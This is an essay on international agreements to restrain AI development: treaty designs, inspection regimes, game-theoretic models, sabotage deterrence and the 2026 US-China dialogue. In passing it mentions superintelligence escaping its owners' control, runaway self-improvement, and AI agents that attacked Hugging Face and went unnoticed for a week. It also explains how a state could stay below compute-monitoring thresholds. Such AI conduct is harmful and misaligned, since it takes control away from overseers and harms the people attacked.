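If Congress paused every American AI developer, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI could continue. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

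So governments face much the same choice as companies, but no government has authority over them. The International Court of Justice can rule only on disputes that both states allow it to hear. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

States have partial substitutes for enforcement. They can check what the other is doing, keep to a limit only while the other does, share the gains from cooperating, and threaten to retaliate against a cheat. The main proposals combine these in different ways:

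| Design | Who judges a breach | Who enforces the judgment | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the atomic agency | A board of member states, after inspectors report | The Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes it | Sites it never declared |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China together | Either of them alone, if they disagree | Small groups of chips and small research teams |
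| Joint laboratory | Each country, from what its own staff see | Each country, by withdrawing staff, chips and money | A better laboratory at home |
| Threat of sabotage | Each country's intelligence agencies | Each country's hackers and armed forces | Whatever the other's spies miss |

### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

How well any of these could work depends on what a state gains by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They then argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

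1. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
2. The advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump too quickly for other states to respond, and a sudden jump also leaves the least time to make sure that the system is under control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner.
3. The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies.

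Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and p + 1 from racing, so it should hold back when p is more than one-ninth. With these payoffs, even quite poor inspections could give each state enough confidence to hold back.

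That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If the payoff were 9, p would have to be more than one-half. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough.

Another of their examples shows how a government's beliefs affect the choice. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will race. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would change their minds. But if they put the chance of losing control at 1%, inspections would have to cut the 20% to below 1%. The argument is therefore a good reply to people who believe superintelligence would bring a great advantage but could escape control. It will not persuade a government that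 sees the advantage and dismisses the risk.

### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology.

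The agency's inspectors can audit the material a country has declared and monitor it with seals and cameras. In countries that have accepted an additional protocol, they can also look for undeclared material elsewhere. But the agency cannot force its way into a site, and it can impose few penalties beyond withdrawing technical help. In 1993 it demanded access to two North Korean sites after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency could only report this to the Security Council, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

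A bigger problem for AI is that the agency does not police the rivalry between the nuclear powers. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and in those five, inspectors see only the civilian sites that each government offers. Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals through separate treaties and mostly verified each other's compliance. A similar AI agency could help to stop other countries from overtaking the United States and China if those two slowed down together, but it would be much less useful when one of them accused the other.

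The agency's record with other countries is still encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers might grow rapidly. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. American protection of its allies partly explains this. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* also describes a debate over whether the regime has done more harm than good, in which critics object to its policy of sharing peaceful nuclear technology. This objection would apply strongly to AI, whose safe and dangerous uses overlap at least as much as those of nuclear technology.

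### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a technological leader could use a bargain like the nuclear one to persuade a rival not to race. In their model, two states try to build "transformative AI", and one starts ahead. In each round, a state can fund research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Neither knows how many discoveries it needs for the final breakthrough. The first to reach it gains a lasting benefit, while the other suffers a lasting loss.

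Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is sure to win the race, the follower gets technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

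Paying the follower to stay out of the race would not work as well as sharing discoveries with it. The follower would fall further behind with each round of restraint, until it could no longer threaten to rejoin the race and the leader had no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it would refuse the money. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats.

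The deal often requires a gap between the states that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep the deal when they are two discoveries apart. If they are one apart, the follower would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If they are three or more apart, the leader would rather stop sharing because it will probably win anyway. When ordinary AI advances are valuable enough in themselves, no gap sustains the deal.

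Stafford and Trager show that such deals can survive imperfect monitoring. The leader could cheat by concealing discoveries that it doesn't turn into products, and the follower could cheat by running small research projects, but neither would necessarily ruin the deal.

As a way of pacing AI, though, the deal is seriously limited, because it takes the follower out of the race but lets the leader keep researching without slowing down. The follower must also accept that its rival will make the final breakthrough, which is hard for a government that fears domination. The United States currently does nearly the opposite of sharing, since it restricts China's access to advanced chips.

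### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restrictions on both the United States and China. The two countries would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions.

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Some developers were already exceeding the upper limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would therefore impose a halt rather than pace development, and the halt could last decades while researchers work on alignment.

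To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to move its AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be exempt. The coalition would also track new chips, starting at the factory. Most of them come from Taiwan, which could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

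A cheat might keep a group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring. MIRI's researchers estimate that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10²² operations, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years. But better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After three more years at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under four weeks.

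The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. This would be much harder to check because research ideas take up no space and use no electricity. MIRI's researchers propose interviewing scientists, tracking where former AI researchers work, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them. They accept that a small team using ordinary computers could escape notice.

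### How the treaty would handle a suspected breach

Suppose a Chinese engineer tells American officials about an undeclared data centre. The treaty sets out what happens next:

1. The United States tells China, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days.
2. If the explanation is not good enough, the United States can ask the council for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The council must agree by consensus.
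3. China must then open the site within 24 hours to inspectors whom both countries have approved. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.
4. If the council finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

But the council acts by consensus and China is a member, so China could apparently block the inspection and then any finding against it. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even with that rule, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that countries may not use a right to inspect.

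The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles may be a better precedent. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at listed sites, which each could use without the other's vote. MIRI's draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and it could keep that limit while dropping the vote requirement.

If China blocked the inspection, the United States could still act on its own. The draft allows any member with credible evidence of a dangerous violation to take protective action as a last resort, normally after trying measures such as sanctions. That member must explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop, and the others promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the country that took it could also block an unfavourable finding.

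So the two most powerful members have no arbiter between them. Each judges the other and enforces its own judgment. The procedure is still useful because it gives an innocent country a quick way to clear itself before its rival takes drastic action.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think countries would give up too much by halting AI development. A country that builds fewer nuclear weapons can spend the money on housing or hospitals, but one that stops developing AI loses medicines, inventions and wealth that the same models might have produced. Because a model costs almost nothing to copy, a leader could instead bring its rival level immediately by sharing it. But each country would suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one.

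One proposal is for the United States and China to jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. It would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI funding into it. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's models. Each would also get about half of the chips for running them, because a country with 10,000 times as many chips could run 10,000 times as many copies.

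Neither country would need a verifier inside the joint laboratory, because its own researchers would see the work. But either could cheat by taking what its staff had learned and using it in a secret laboratory at home, where even a modest improvement would put it ahead. Each would therefore have to inspect the other's data centres to be sure that the joint laboratory was still the best. The temptation to cheat would be smaller than in an ordinary race, though, because a country would gain only its secret model's lead over the shared one.

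A joint laboratory also wouldn't slow development by itself. It would have to stay ahead of Anthropic, Google and every other developer, so it would be racing them unless the two governments restrained those companies. With those restraints, the laboratory could take longer over safety without either country fearing that the other would get ahead. A joint laboratory could therefore complement national regulation, but it would be a poor substitute for it.

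### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

A state can also try to deter a rival without any agreement, by threatening to wreck its most dangerous AI projects. Hackers could corrupt a training run, saboteurs could cut a data centre's power, and missiles could destroy it. The United States and Israel reportedly used the computer worm Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Goldstein and Salib note that experts dispute whether a country could disable a rival's AI by force without starting a full-scale war.

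A government would also have to carry out the threat before the rival succeeds, and so act on incomplete intelligence. Suppose it considers losing the race as bad as a major war, and expects an attack to stop the project. It does better to attack whenever the chance that the project is about to succeed is greater than the chance that the attack leads to war. If it thinks a cyberattack has only a 5% chance of leading to war, it would attack even when it sees a 10% chance that the project is about to succeed, and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Discreet sabotage therefore makes the threat more believable but also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

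An agreement would reduce that danger by defining what counts as a breach, and inspections would let an innocent country prove it had not committed one. Without these measures, a developer would have little way of knowing which training run might provoke an attack.

This is one reason to prefer a deal, which the AI Futures Project recommends in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the scenario's two governments consider racing, sabotage, a slowdown and a shutdown before choosing a more complex agreement. Governments and auditors then track large data centres and large chip shipments. In *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the scenario calls a joint regulatory regime its linchpin.

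The deal in the scenario bans runaway recursive self-improvement and delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that, even with this delay, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Either country could still resort to sabotage if it believed the other was cheating, but inspectors would usually get a chance to settle the matter first.

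### Would China join, and could anyone check?

Sceptics doubt that China would accept any such deal. The *Global Times* has already described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle which country will be ahead afterwards. To attract China, Plan A offers it access to algorithms and time to catch up, concessions he thinks Washington would reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

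Friedman is right that better inspections cannot solve this problem. But the sharing model shows that a bargain which keeps the gap constant can sometimes suit both sides, and a mediator who hears each side in private might find terms that direct talks would miss. The more both governments fear a race, the more willing each will be to accept terms it dislikes. MIRI's researchers concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full treaty. Friedman's objection is therefore strong against a long halt but much weaker against agreements to report incidents or use the same safety tests, which would have little effect on the American lead.

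The other doubt is about checking compliance. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, since military and civilian uses look alike and AI will soon be everywhere. But they think that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that governments could keep their military AI in other buildings.

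This reply is only partly convincing. Satellite images cannot show what a data centre is doing, which is why MIRI's treaty would put inspectors inside. Katzke and Futerman also admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many small sites or needed much less computing power. Large training runs are therefore the easiest thing to limit, and research is the hardest. Waiting makes both harder to limit, because chips spread and training methods improve.

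### The dialogue and China's proposed organisation

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue between the United States and China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The wording each side published commits them to exchange views and set up the channel, but does not mention inspections or limits on training.

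Even a simple channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have blamed the American government. But OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents were doing, so Washington could not have given an early warning. The channel would work much better if each country also required its developers to report incidents quickly.

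By November the agenda had grown a little. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. Common tests could later help the two countries define a breach. But Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so his government had not accepted the case for mutual restraint.

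China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. The proposal emphasised common rules and standards and wider access to AI for developing countries, but it did not describe inspectors or limits on training. If the organisation later took on such work, Washington would probably doubt that a body based in Shanghai could judge Chinese developers impartially, and Beijing would have similar doubts about one based in Washington.
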